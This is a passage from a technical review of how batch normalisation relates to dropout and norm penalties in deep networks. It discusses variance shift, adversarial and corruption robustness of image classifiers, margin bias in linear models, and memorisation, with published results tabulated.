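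The analogy becomes weaker in deeper networks. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2018) finds that dropout in ReLU networks with squared loss can produce negative weights on simple datasets where the correct output is just the sum of the inputs. *Dropout Explicit Forms and Capacity Control* finds that dropout does not usefully limit the capacity of two-layer linear networks without an extra assumption about the input features, but does so in networks with convolution or a nonlinearity.

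### How much dropout is batch noise worth?

The formulas for the two kinds of noise allow a rough comparison. For a Gaussian activation with β = 0, batch noise adds an average variance of about 1.5γ²/M to BN's output, where M is the batch size. Dropout right after BN adds γ²δ/(1 − δ). The two are equal at these dropout rates:

| Batch size | Equivalent dropout rate |
|---|---|
| 32 | 4.5% |
| 128 | 1.2% |
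| 1,024 | 0.15% |

In convolutional layers the equivalent dropout rates are usually lower, because BN also averages over positions. The original Inception used a dropout rate of 40%, which adds about 14 times as much variance to a layer as batch noise does at M = 32. BN adds noise in many layers, so the totals may be closer. Dropout also draws a separate error for every example and unit, while all the examples in a batch share BN's errors.

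### The link to the embedding

Dauphin and Cubuk propose a connection that does not depend on batch noise. They apply the squared-loss formula to dropout on the feature embedding. Apart from a factor for the dropout rate, the penalty is

Σ_j E[Emb_j²] · Σ_k W_kj²

where W_kj is the weight from feature j to output k. It cannot exceed ‖W‖² E‖Emb‖², the sum of all the squared final weights times the mean squared length of the embedding. In the two-feature example this limit is 8 × 10 = 80, twice the actual penalty of 40.

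If γ and β are small, BN keeps the embedding's norm small, and weight decay can keep W small. Dropout then cannot raise the squared loss by much. Dauphin and Cubuk conclude that BN already has a regularising effect similar to dropout's, which may explain why BN networks tend to gain less from dropout.

The bound guarantees a small dropout penalty when the embedding is short and the final weights are small, but the penalty can also be small with a long embedding if the final weights are small enough. Minimising the dropout penalty is therefore not the same as minimising the length of the embedding.

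Dauphin and Cubuk also argue that, if the features are nearly uncorrelated, the dropout penalty approximately equals the network's mean squared output, which functional L^2 penalises. Strictly, the products of different features have to average to zero. ReLU features are never negative, so their products have a positive average even when the features are uncorrelated. For classification losses, the approximation also requires the network to make unconfident predictions, which Dauphin and Cubuk expect only at the start of training. A related upper bound involving the embedding does not need this assumption.

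### Tolerance to dropout at test time

If BN and embedding L^2 regularise in the same way as dropout, networks trained with them should tolerate dropout even if they were trained without it. Dauphin and Cubuk tested this by training ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet without dropout, then applying 50% dropout at test time.

| Training method | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No BN | 22.8 |
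| Embedding L^2, no BN | 18.5 |
| BN | 11.0 |

BN halves the loss of accuracy when features are missing, which is good evidence of some overlap with dropout. The embedding penalty reduces this loss by 4.3 points, or 36% of BN's 11.8-point reduction, even though it recovered BN's entire gain in ordinary accuracy in the same architecture.

This tolerance depends more on how the network spreads its evidence over the features than on the length of the embedding. If an output depends on one feature, 50% dropout erases it half the time, but if it depends equally on 16 features, the typical error is only a quarter of the output. Length cannot explain the tolerance by itself, because halving every feature halves both the outputs and the errors from dropout, so the classifications stay the same if the final layer has no constant terms.

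An L^2 penalty encourages some spreading, which may be why applying one to the embeddings helps at all. BN's larger effect fits Luo and colleagues' claim that noise in the batch mean discourages reliance on single units, but the experiment does not separate batch noise from BN's other effects.

### Dropout in networks that already have BN

Dropout can still improve a network with BN. In Dauphin and Cubuk's experiments with EfficientNet-B8, dropout before the final layer raised ImageNet accuracy about as much as embedding L^2 did, even though the network already used BN, strong data augmentation and stochastic depth.

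Dropout and embedding L^2 may regularise this network in the same way, since their gains are similar (0.8 and 0.9 points), but two unrelated regularisers could also produce these gains. Dauphin and Cubuk did not test them together. If they were interchangeable, combining them should do little better than using either one at its best strength.

Luo and colleagues tried dropout where BN's noise is weak, using a large batch size. Their ResNet-18 had lost accuracy when they raised the batch size from 128 to 1,024. Adding 10% dropout after each residual block lowered the large-batch network's validation loss and raised its accuracy by a wide margin, as we would expect if dropout replaced the missing batch noise.

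However, by the rough measure above, 10% dropout adds about 11 times as much noise variance to a layer as the larger batch removed, so dropout may have supplied a different or stronger form of regularisation instead of restoring what BN had lost. Luo and colleagues also describe no run with dropout at a batch size of 128, which would show whether dropout helps less when batch noise is stronger. Labatie and colleagues come closer to this test by comparing BN networks with networks that use proxy normalisation, which lacks batch noise. Extra regularisation did little for the BN networks but consistently improved the others.

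Luo and colleagues then added 20% dropout to the same network with WN, which also has no batch noise. Accuracy rose from about 90% to 93%, just below BN, so most of WN's deficit in this network evidently came from a lack of regularisation. They attribute the rest to activations in deep networks being far from Gaussian, which makes WN a poor substitute for PN. Gitman and Ginsburg found a much larger deficit with WN when they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and dropout did not eliminate it.

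These results seem to conflict with Ioffe and Szegedy's advice to weaken or remove dropout, and Luo and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, earlier experiments used small batches, such as 32. In their view, the noise from these batches already regularised strongly, and more noise only made training less stable. Second, earlier networks usually had dropout before BN, which gives BN different variances in training and testing. Luo and colleagues put dropout after BN and kept successive dropout layers a whole residual block apart.

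### Variance shift

Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* that dropout keeps the average activation the same in training and testing but increases the variance in training only. BN stores the larger variance and then uses it at test time, when dropout is off.

The toy unit from the first section has activations of 3, 9, 11 and 17, with mean 10 and variance 25. Dropout at a rate of 50% sets each activation to zero half the time and doubles it otherwise. The mean stays at 10, but the mean square rises from 125 to 250, so the variance rises to 150. BN therefore stores a standard deviation of 12.2 instead of 5.

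At test time the activations are again 3, 9, 11 and 17. BN normalises them to −0.57, −0.08, 0.08 and 0.57 instead of the correct −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. The next layer's inputs have less than half the spread they had in training, so its stored statistics are also wrong, and the errors can grow from layer to layer. Li and colleagues found that networks with 50% dropout misclassified training images in test mode that they had classified correctly in training mode with the same weights.

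For an activation with mean μ and variance σ², the variance during training is

(μ² + σ²)/(1 − δ) − μ²

If μ = 0, dropout at 10% multiplies the variance by 1/0.9, so the test variance is 90% of the stored variance. In the toy unit, the test variance is only 64% of the stored variance at the same rate, because the unit's large mean increases the variance that dropout adds.

The shift is usually smaller when a layer of weights separates dropout from BN. Each activation entering BN is then a weighted sum of many inputs. Dropout's independent errors partly cancel in this sum, while correlated inputs can reinforce one another. Li and colleagues express the effect through D = (Σw)²/Σw², which is large when a unit has many weights of mostly the same sign. If the inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and pairwise correlation r, the ratio of test variance to training variance is

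(1 + r(D − 1)) / (1/(1 − δ) + r(D − 1))

On CIFAR-10, the average D was 2.9 in a narrow 110-layer ResNet and 52.7 in a Wide ResNet. With r = 0.1 and 50% dropout, these values give ratios of 0.54 and 0.86. The difference can explain why dropout between the convolutions works better in Wide ResNets than in most other BN networks.

Putting dropout after BN within one layer does not remove the problem if another BN layer follows. *Rethinking the Usage of Batch Normalization and Dropout* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combines BN and dropout into a single layer placed before every layer of weights, to make the inputs to those weights more independent and speed up training. In a network with several of these combined layers, the dropout in one still comes before the BN in the next.

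### Results by placement

Li and colleagues tested three placements of dropout in four image classifiers. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-100, in per cent, averaged over five runs with 50% dropout. In the second column, every block has dropout right before its last BN layer, and in the third, every block has it before its last convolution. In the fourth, the only dropout layer comes after all the BN layers, just before the classifier.

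| Network | No dropout | Right before BN | Before a convolution | After all BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 23.73 | 32.45 | 25.50 | 23.76 |
| DenseNet | 22.58 | 31.45 | 25.00 | 23.49 |
| ResNeXt | 17.78 | 19.04 | 19.33 | 18.26 |
| Wide ResNet | 19.17 | 21.08 | 19.48 | 19.25 |

Dropout right before BN does by far the most damage in the two narrow networks. Dropout after all the BN layers does little harm even at 50%, and lower rates sometimes help. The best of four rates reduced DenseNet's error by 0.72 points and ResNet-110's by 0.30, but made almost no difference to the other two networks. Selecting the best rate probably overstates the benefit.

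The results on ImageNet are more consistent. Adding 20% dropout after the last BN layer reduced error by 0.22 points in a ResNet-200, 0.23 in a ResNeXt-101 and 0.21 in an SENet, again averaged over five runs. EfficientNet-B8, which also has its dropout there, where it cannot cause variance shift, gained more. Dropout can therefore add to BN when the stored statistics remain correct, but the gains are modest.

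Li and colleagues also tried a gentler form of noise, which multiplies each activation by a random number between 1 − b and 1 + b. At b = 0.1, the test variance of an activation with mean zero is 99.7% of its training variance, compared with 90% for dropout at 10%. The shift is smaller only because there is less noise, though they present the method as a more stable alternative to dropout. At b = 0.58, the noise variance matches that of 10% dropout, and the test variance is also 90% of the training variance. The gentler noise reduced the best CIFAR-100 errors by 0.04 to 0.30 points, so a little noise inside the blocks can help even though it shifts the variance slightly.

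### How much of the damage is due to wrong statistics

A poor result from combining BN and dropout does not show that they have the same regularising effect. BN's means and variances are collected with dropout on, so they can be wrong once dropout is turned off. To measure the effect of this mismatch, Li and colleagues turned dropout off, passed the training data through the trained networks and recomputed the means and variances without changing any weights.

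When dropout came right before BN, the correction lowered ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-100 from 32.45% to 26.57%, and DenseNet's from 31.45% to 26.98%. This removed 67% and 50%, respectively, of the error that dropout had added. Redundant regularisation cannot explain that share of the added error, because the correction did not change what the networks had learned.

With dropout before a convolution, the correction returned the Wide ResNet to the error rate it had without dropout. It removed only 45% of the added error in DenseNet, 17% in ResNet-110 and 15% in ResNeXt, so the rest must have another cause. BN may already have regularised these networks enough, so that dropout pushed them into underfitting. But DenseNet had only 0.8 million parameters and ResNet-110 had 1.8 million, so 50% dropout may have been too strong for them with or without BN.

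The DenseNet results with dropout after all the BN layers support this second explanation. A dropout rate of 10% reduced the error, but a rate of 50% raised it by 0.91 points even though no BN layer followed the dropout. To test whether BN made the higher rate excessive, we would need to try the same rates in a well-initialised DenseNet without BN. If BN and dropout share a regularising effect, the best dropout rate should be higher without BN.

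## Do batch normalisation and norm penalties produce the same kind of network?

If BN works as a norm penalty, a BN network and a penalised network should have similar accuracy on clean images and also respond similarly when their inputs are noisy or some of their units fail.

Researchers mostly disturb the inputs in one of three ways. Random noise adds a separate error to each pixel. Common corruptions imitate effects seen in real photographs, such as blur, fog and compression. An adversarial attack uses the network's gradients to find a small change to the image that raises the loss as much as possible. The attack usually limits how much each pixel's value can change, which bounds the L^∞ norm of the change.

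### Handwritten digits with BN or weight decay

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) compare BN with weight decay most directly, in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. They trained a network with two hidden layers on the MNIST digits, with or without BN in one hidden layer. They also trained on images enlarged from 28 to 56 pixels across, with and without L^2 weight decay. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, including accuracy under noise with the same variance as the clean images and under an attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1.

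| Image width | Weight decay | BN | Clean | Noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | no | no | 97.95 | 93.0 | 66.7 |
| 28 | no | yes | 97.88 | 76.6 | 22.9 |
| 56 | no | no | 98.19 | 93.8 | 53.2 |
| 56 | no | yes | 98.22 | 79.3 | 8.6 |
| 56 | yes | no | 97.62 | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| 56 | yes | yes | 96.23 | 90.2 | 66.2 |

On the 28-pixel images, BN changes clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points but lowers accuracy by 16.4 points under noise and 43.8 under attack. On the 56-pixel images, weight decay raises the plain network's accuracy under attack by 34.7 points, whereas BN lowers it by 44.6. They also have opposite effects under noise. If BN were a mild L^2 penalty on the weights, its effect should have been in the same direction as weight decay's, but smaller.

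Weight decay also helps the BN network, raising its accuracy under attack from 8.6% to 66.2% while lowering its clean accuracy by two points. Weight decay can limit the function this network computes because only one of its layers has BN.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Galloway and colleagues chose the strength of weight decay on a linear model and reused it unchanged, so it may not have been the best setting for either network. They also describe their attacks as sufficient to show a disparity, not as a formal security evaluation. Finally, BN does not improve clean accuracy on these digits, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect that helps BN networks generalise also makes them fragile.

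### Image size and vulnerability

Earlier theoretical work by other researchers had predicted that vulnerability to attack grows in proportion to image width. Galloway and colleagues tested this with a linear classifier. Without weight decay, its accuracy under attack fell from 54% at a width of 28 pixels to about 18% at 56 and 5% at 84. With weight decay, accuracy under attack stayed within 4% of its original value at every width up to 112, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 1.2 points. Vulnerability therefore doesn't have to increase with the number of pixels.

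Galloway and colleagues explain this through the scale of the loss. A linear classifier's output is the length of its weight vector times the example's distance from the decision boundary. When the weight vector is long, correctly classified examples have almost no loss, so a few difficult examples determine the boundary. With a shorter weight vector, all the examples influence it. Larger images have longer input vectors, which increase the outputs, so the penalty has to be stronger. They raised λ from 0.01 at 56 pixels to 0.05 at 112.

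A small example suggests another reason. Doubling the width and height of an image turns each pixel into four identical copies. A weight of 1 on the original pixel can be replaced by a weight of ¼ on each copy, or by weights of ¾, −¼, ¼ and ¼. Both sets add up to 1, so they give the same output on every clean image. An attack that moves each copy by 0.1 in the worst direction changes the output by 0.1 with the first set and 0.15 with the second. The squared L^2 norms are 0.25 and 0.75, so weight decay favours the safer first set, much as it favoured equal weights for the two thermometers.

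BN treats the two sets of weights identically because they produce the same activations on every clean image, and therefore the same mean and standard deviation. An L^2 penalty limits the weights even in directions where the training data never vary, but BN depends only on the activations that the training data produce.

### Photographs

Galloway and colleagues found the same pattern on photographs, using an eight-layer VGG network and a Wide ResNet. Each cell gives the accuracy without BN, then with it.

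| | Clean | Noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, SVHN | 92.6, 94.5 | 83.6, 78.1 | 27.1, 10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 87.9, 88.7 | 79, 73 | 52.9, 35.7 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6, 95.9 | 69, 58 | 20.3, 14.9 |

BN improves clean accuracy in every row and lowers the other two accuracies. The Wide ResNet without BN used Fixup but kept one BN layer just before the classifier, so the table may understate the difference. Raising the learning rate with BN did not restore the lost robustness. These experiments did not compare BN with weight decay, so the evidence that the two have opposite effects comes only from the digit experiments.

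The results on ImageNet are more mixed. In four pairs of publicly available VGG networks, BN lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the network's top five predictions) under attack by 8.5 to 11 points. But it raised accuracy under noise in three of the four pairs, by up to 4.7 points. So BN networks are not always more sensitive to random noise.

An attack can also fail because a network's gradients are uninformative, which makes the network look more robust than it is. To check for this, Galloway and colleagues designed attacks on one network and applied them to another. The networks without BN were still more robust, so uninformative gradients do not explain their advantage.

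The size of the effect depends heavily on the attack and the training. *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also compares VGG networks with and without BN. Three kinds of attack succeeded more often against the BN networks, but only by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points.

### Useful but fragile features

*Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2021) attributes the effect to the features that BN helps a network learn. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label. It is robust if it still does so after the worst small change to the image, and fragile otherwise. A faint texture can be both useful and fragile. In this account, BN raises clean accuracy by helping the network learn more useful features, many of which are fragile.

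One test of this used images whose robust features pointed to one class and whose fragile features pointed to another. A BN network followed the robust features at first but later switched to the fragile ones. Without BN, the network followed the robust features throughout. On a second dataset, which had only fragile features, the network without BN never did better than guessing, while the BN network began to learn after about 25 epochs.

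Other normalisers have the same drawback. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 29.2% without normalisation, 9.2% with BN, 7.2% with layer normalisation and 6.4% with group normalisation. The last two have no batch noise, so batch noise is not needed to make a network fragile. It may even protect a little. Galloway and colleagues found that BN networks became less robust as the batch size grew, which reduces the noise, although they also raised the learning rate with the batch size.

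Benz and colleagues leave open why normalisation favours fragile features. One possible reason is that BN removes the extra penalty for using features that barely vary, as it does in the convex problem that Ergen, Sahiner and colleagues derived. Suppose two features predict the label equally well, but one has a standard deviation of 10 across images and the other 0.1. Without BN, the second needs a weight 100 times as large to have the same influence, so its squared L^2 penalty is 10,000 times as large. If each feature feeds its own BN unit, both normalised activations have a standard deviation of 1, and the difference in penalty disappears. An attack that moves both features by 0.1 shifts the first normalised activation by 0.01 and the second by 1.

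BN can also undo a direct limit on the weights. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) examines networks that limit the spectral norm of each convolution, the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. Leaving the BN layers without such a limit may cancel the benefit. BN multiplies each activation by γ/σ, so shrinking the preceding weights also shrinks σ and raises γ/σ.

*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network with batch normalisation can amplify some small input changes by a factor that grows exponentially with depth, even if no layer of weights stretches its input. Without batch normalisation, a linear network with the same weights would not amplify any change. The proof concerns the worst case. In the paper's simulations, specially constructed pairs of inputs moved apart exponentially,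 but randomly chosen nearby pairs did not.

Their construction takes a batch of inputs that doesn't vary in some direction and adds a little variation there, which repeated normalisation then enlarges. Soleymani and colleagues found a similar pattern in a trained ResNet-56 with BN. Noise that introduced new directions into an image did much more damage than equally strong noise that only changed the strength of existing ones. Testing a network with BN doesn't show that BN caused the difference, though.

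### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training examples, can remove much of the difference. When Benz and colleagues trained only on attacked images, BN had no effect on robust accuracy. They argue that this training makes the network discard fragile features with or without BN.

Training on a mix of clean and attacked images is harder with BN, because the two groups have different means and standard deviations. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) avoids the problem by removing every BN layer. Its ResNet-50 reached 74.06% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, only two points below standard training.

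Zeise and Vlaar (2025), in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, study how different ways of training the BN layers during adversarial training affect robustness. Vlaar points out that these layers typically hold less than 0.2% of a network's trainable parameters. Such a small share contributes little to the total norm of the parameters, so if the layers have the outsized effect that the title reports, the total norm is a poor guide to robustness.

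### Common corruptions and the activation penalties

Activation penalties are another proposed equivalent of BN, besides weight decay. Dauphin and Cubuk tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions of several strengths to the CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives their Wide ResNets' percentage accuracies, averaged over 15 corruptions.

| | Clean | Corrupted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
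| No BN | 94.9 | 82.8 | 12.1 |
| BN | 96.1 | 82.8 | 13.3 |
| Standardising loss | 95.0 | 83.4 | 11.6 |
| Functional L^2 | 95.5 | 84.1 | 11.4 |
| Embedding L^2 | 95.5 | 84.1 | 11.4 |

BN improves accuracy by 1.2 points on clean images but gives no gain on corrupted ones. The two norm penalties gain only half as much on clean images but improve accuracy on corrupted images by 1.3 points. A weaker version of BN would not outperform BN on corrupted images. The reported spreads are 0.1 to 0.3 points, so random variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

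Dauphin and Cubuk suggest that BN has two opposing effects. Standardising the intermediate layers may improve robustness (the standardising loss improved it by 0.6 points), while something else in BN reduces it by about as much or more. The experiment does not identify the harmful part, but it could be the division by a small σ, which neither norm penalty involves.

Networks with the same average accuracy over many corruptions can also differ widely on individual ones. In Galloway and colleagues' Wide ResNets, BN lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise from 63.3% to 51.2% but raised it by 4.9 points under contrast changes. Benz and colleagues likewise found that networks without normalisation were more robust to noise and less robust to fog and contrast changes. The networks with equal averages of 82.8% may therefore have quite different weaknesses. Accuracies for each corruption would show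 whether the penalised networks share the strengths and weaknesses of the BN network or those of the plain one.

### Uniform and maximum margins

BN and an L^2 penalty can lead to different classifiers even in a linear model without noise. In *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023) train a single linear unit with BN to sort examples into two classes, using full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss. An example's margin is its label, +1 or −1, times its normalised activation.

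Gradient descent with batch normalisation (BN) provably makes all the margins equal, provided that some weight vector gives equal margins and that the initial weights and the learning rate are small. Without BN, gradient descent on the same loss tends towards the classifier with the maximum L^2 margin, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. This classifier also has the smallest L^2 norm among those whose outputs, multiplied by their labels, are all at least 1.

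Suppose the examples with label +1 are (1, 0) and (3, 1), and those with label −1 are (−1, 0) and (−3, −1). The average input is zero, so BN only divides by the standard deviation. The table compares the two solutions. The negative examples mirror the positive ones.

| | Maximum L^2 margin | Uniform margin |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0) | (1, −2) |
| Output for (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Output for (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
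| Distance from the boundary to the nearest example | 1 | 0.45 |
| Smallest margin after BN | 0.45 | 1 |

To give (1, 0) an output of at least 1, the first weight must be at least 1. The second example then has an output of 3, so the smallest weight vector leaves the second weight at zero. For equal outputs, the second weight must be −2, which lowers the 3 to 1. The two classifiers disagree about a new example at (1, 1), which has an output of 1 with weights (1, 0) and −1 with weights (1, −2).

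In the last two rows, each classifier is best by its own measure. BN fixes the mean square of the normalised margins at 1, so the smallest margin cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when all the margins are equal. The uniform-margin classifier is therefore also a maximum-margin classifier, but with the norm of the activations over the training set held fixed instead of the norm of the weights. For this model, BN's constraint is closer to the activation view than to the L^2 weight constraint in the theory of Banburski, Liao and colleagues.

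The uniform classifier is easier to attack in this example. Moving the input (3, 1) to (2.8, 1.4), a distance of 0.45, puts it on the uniform classifier's boundary but leaves it 2.8 away from the maximum-margin classifier's boundary. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) suggests that this difference is one reason its BN networks remained vulnerable however long they trained. But the theorem covers linear models, and in a deep network the fragile features that Benz and colleagues describe could also make it vulnerable.

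Equal margins are not always possible. If we add (1, 1) to the positive examples and (−1, −1) to the negative ones, no weight vector gives all of them the same margin. Cao and colleagues note that equal margins are usually possible when there are at least as many input features as examples. Linear regression on the labels also produces equal margins without BN, so in the linear case BN makes the logistic loss behave more like the squared error.

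Neither kind of margin is better in general. Cao and colleagues extend their result to a convolutional network with one filter, where BN equalises the margins across patches of each image as well as across images. In one of their examples, every patch contains the same signal plus strong independent noise. Equal margins on every patch force the filter to ignore the noise, so the uniform classifier makes no errors on new images. The maximum-margin classifier can let the noise in different patches cancel out on the training images, so it still makes errors on new ones. Cao and colleagues say that examples favouring the maximum margin are equally easy to construct.

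Training also approaches the two solutions at very different speeds. Without BN, the distance from the maximum-margin solution shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, while the differences between training examples' margins shrink much faster with BN. A training run of ordinary length may therefore bring a BN model close to its limit but leave a model without BN well short of the maximum margin.

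### Reliance on single units

Another way to compare networks is to disable their units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set more and more of a network's units (whole channels, in convolutional networks) to zero in random order and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 data, the five that generalised best lost accuracy more slowly than the five that generalised worst.

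BN made networks trained on CIFAR-10 consistently and substantially more tolerant of having channels removed. Morcos and colleagues also measured each channel's class selectivity, which is the difference between its average activation for the class it responds to most and its average for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two. A channel that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Networks without BN had many highly selective channels, while those with BN had far fewer, and their channels carried information about several classes at once.

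These results fit Luo, Wang and colleagues' claim that batch noise discourages a network from relying on any one unit. They also agree with the test in which BN halved the damage from dropout at test time, while the embedding penalty reduced it much less. But Morcos and colleagues did not vary the noise or try other normalisers. BN also gives the channels of a layer more similar scales, which could by itself keep a few from dominating. Training with population statistics would separate these explanations.

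Dropout did not have the same effect. In networks trained on MNIST with dropout rates of 10% to 30%, accuracy on the training images hardly fell until the share of disabled units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy quickly. Morcos and colleagues suggest that such a network can store just enough copies of each piece of information to withstand that rate of dropout. Batch normalisation and dropout can therefore produce different kinds of network, even though both add noise to activations.

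BN networks tolerate missing units but not small changes to their inputs. Both can result from spreading the evidence over many units. If 100 units each contribute 0.01 to an output of 1, disabling one unit lowers the output by only 1%. Independent errors of 0.005 in every unit mostly cancel, typically leaving a total error of 0.05. But an attack that pushes all 100 units by 0.005 in the same direction changes the output by 0.5.

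A network with BN can rely less on single units and still memorise more of its training data. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* found that when some training labels were deliberately wrong, networks with BN fitted more of them than networks without it, even after the same amount of training. In the paper's theory, BN multiplies the improvement in fit to an unusual example at each training step by roughly (γ/σ)². Examples that the network has not yet fitted also increase γ, which strengthens the effect. Gamma decay would reduce γ, but this increase apparently outweighs any such decay in these networks.

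An explicit penalty on γ/σ reversed the effect. With the penalty, the share of wrong labels that a small convolutional network fitted fell from about 100% to nearly zero, and the network fitted the correct labels almost as well as before. But training can also lower this penalty by enlarging the weights before a BN layer, which raises σ and reduces the effective learning rate. The penalty may therefore work partly by slowing training before the network has time to fit the wrong labels. Holding the weight norm fixed while applying the penalty would test this.
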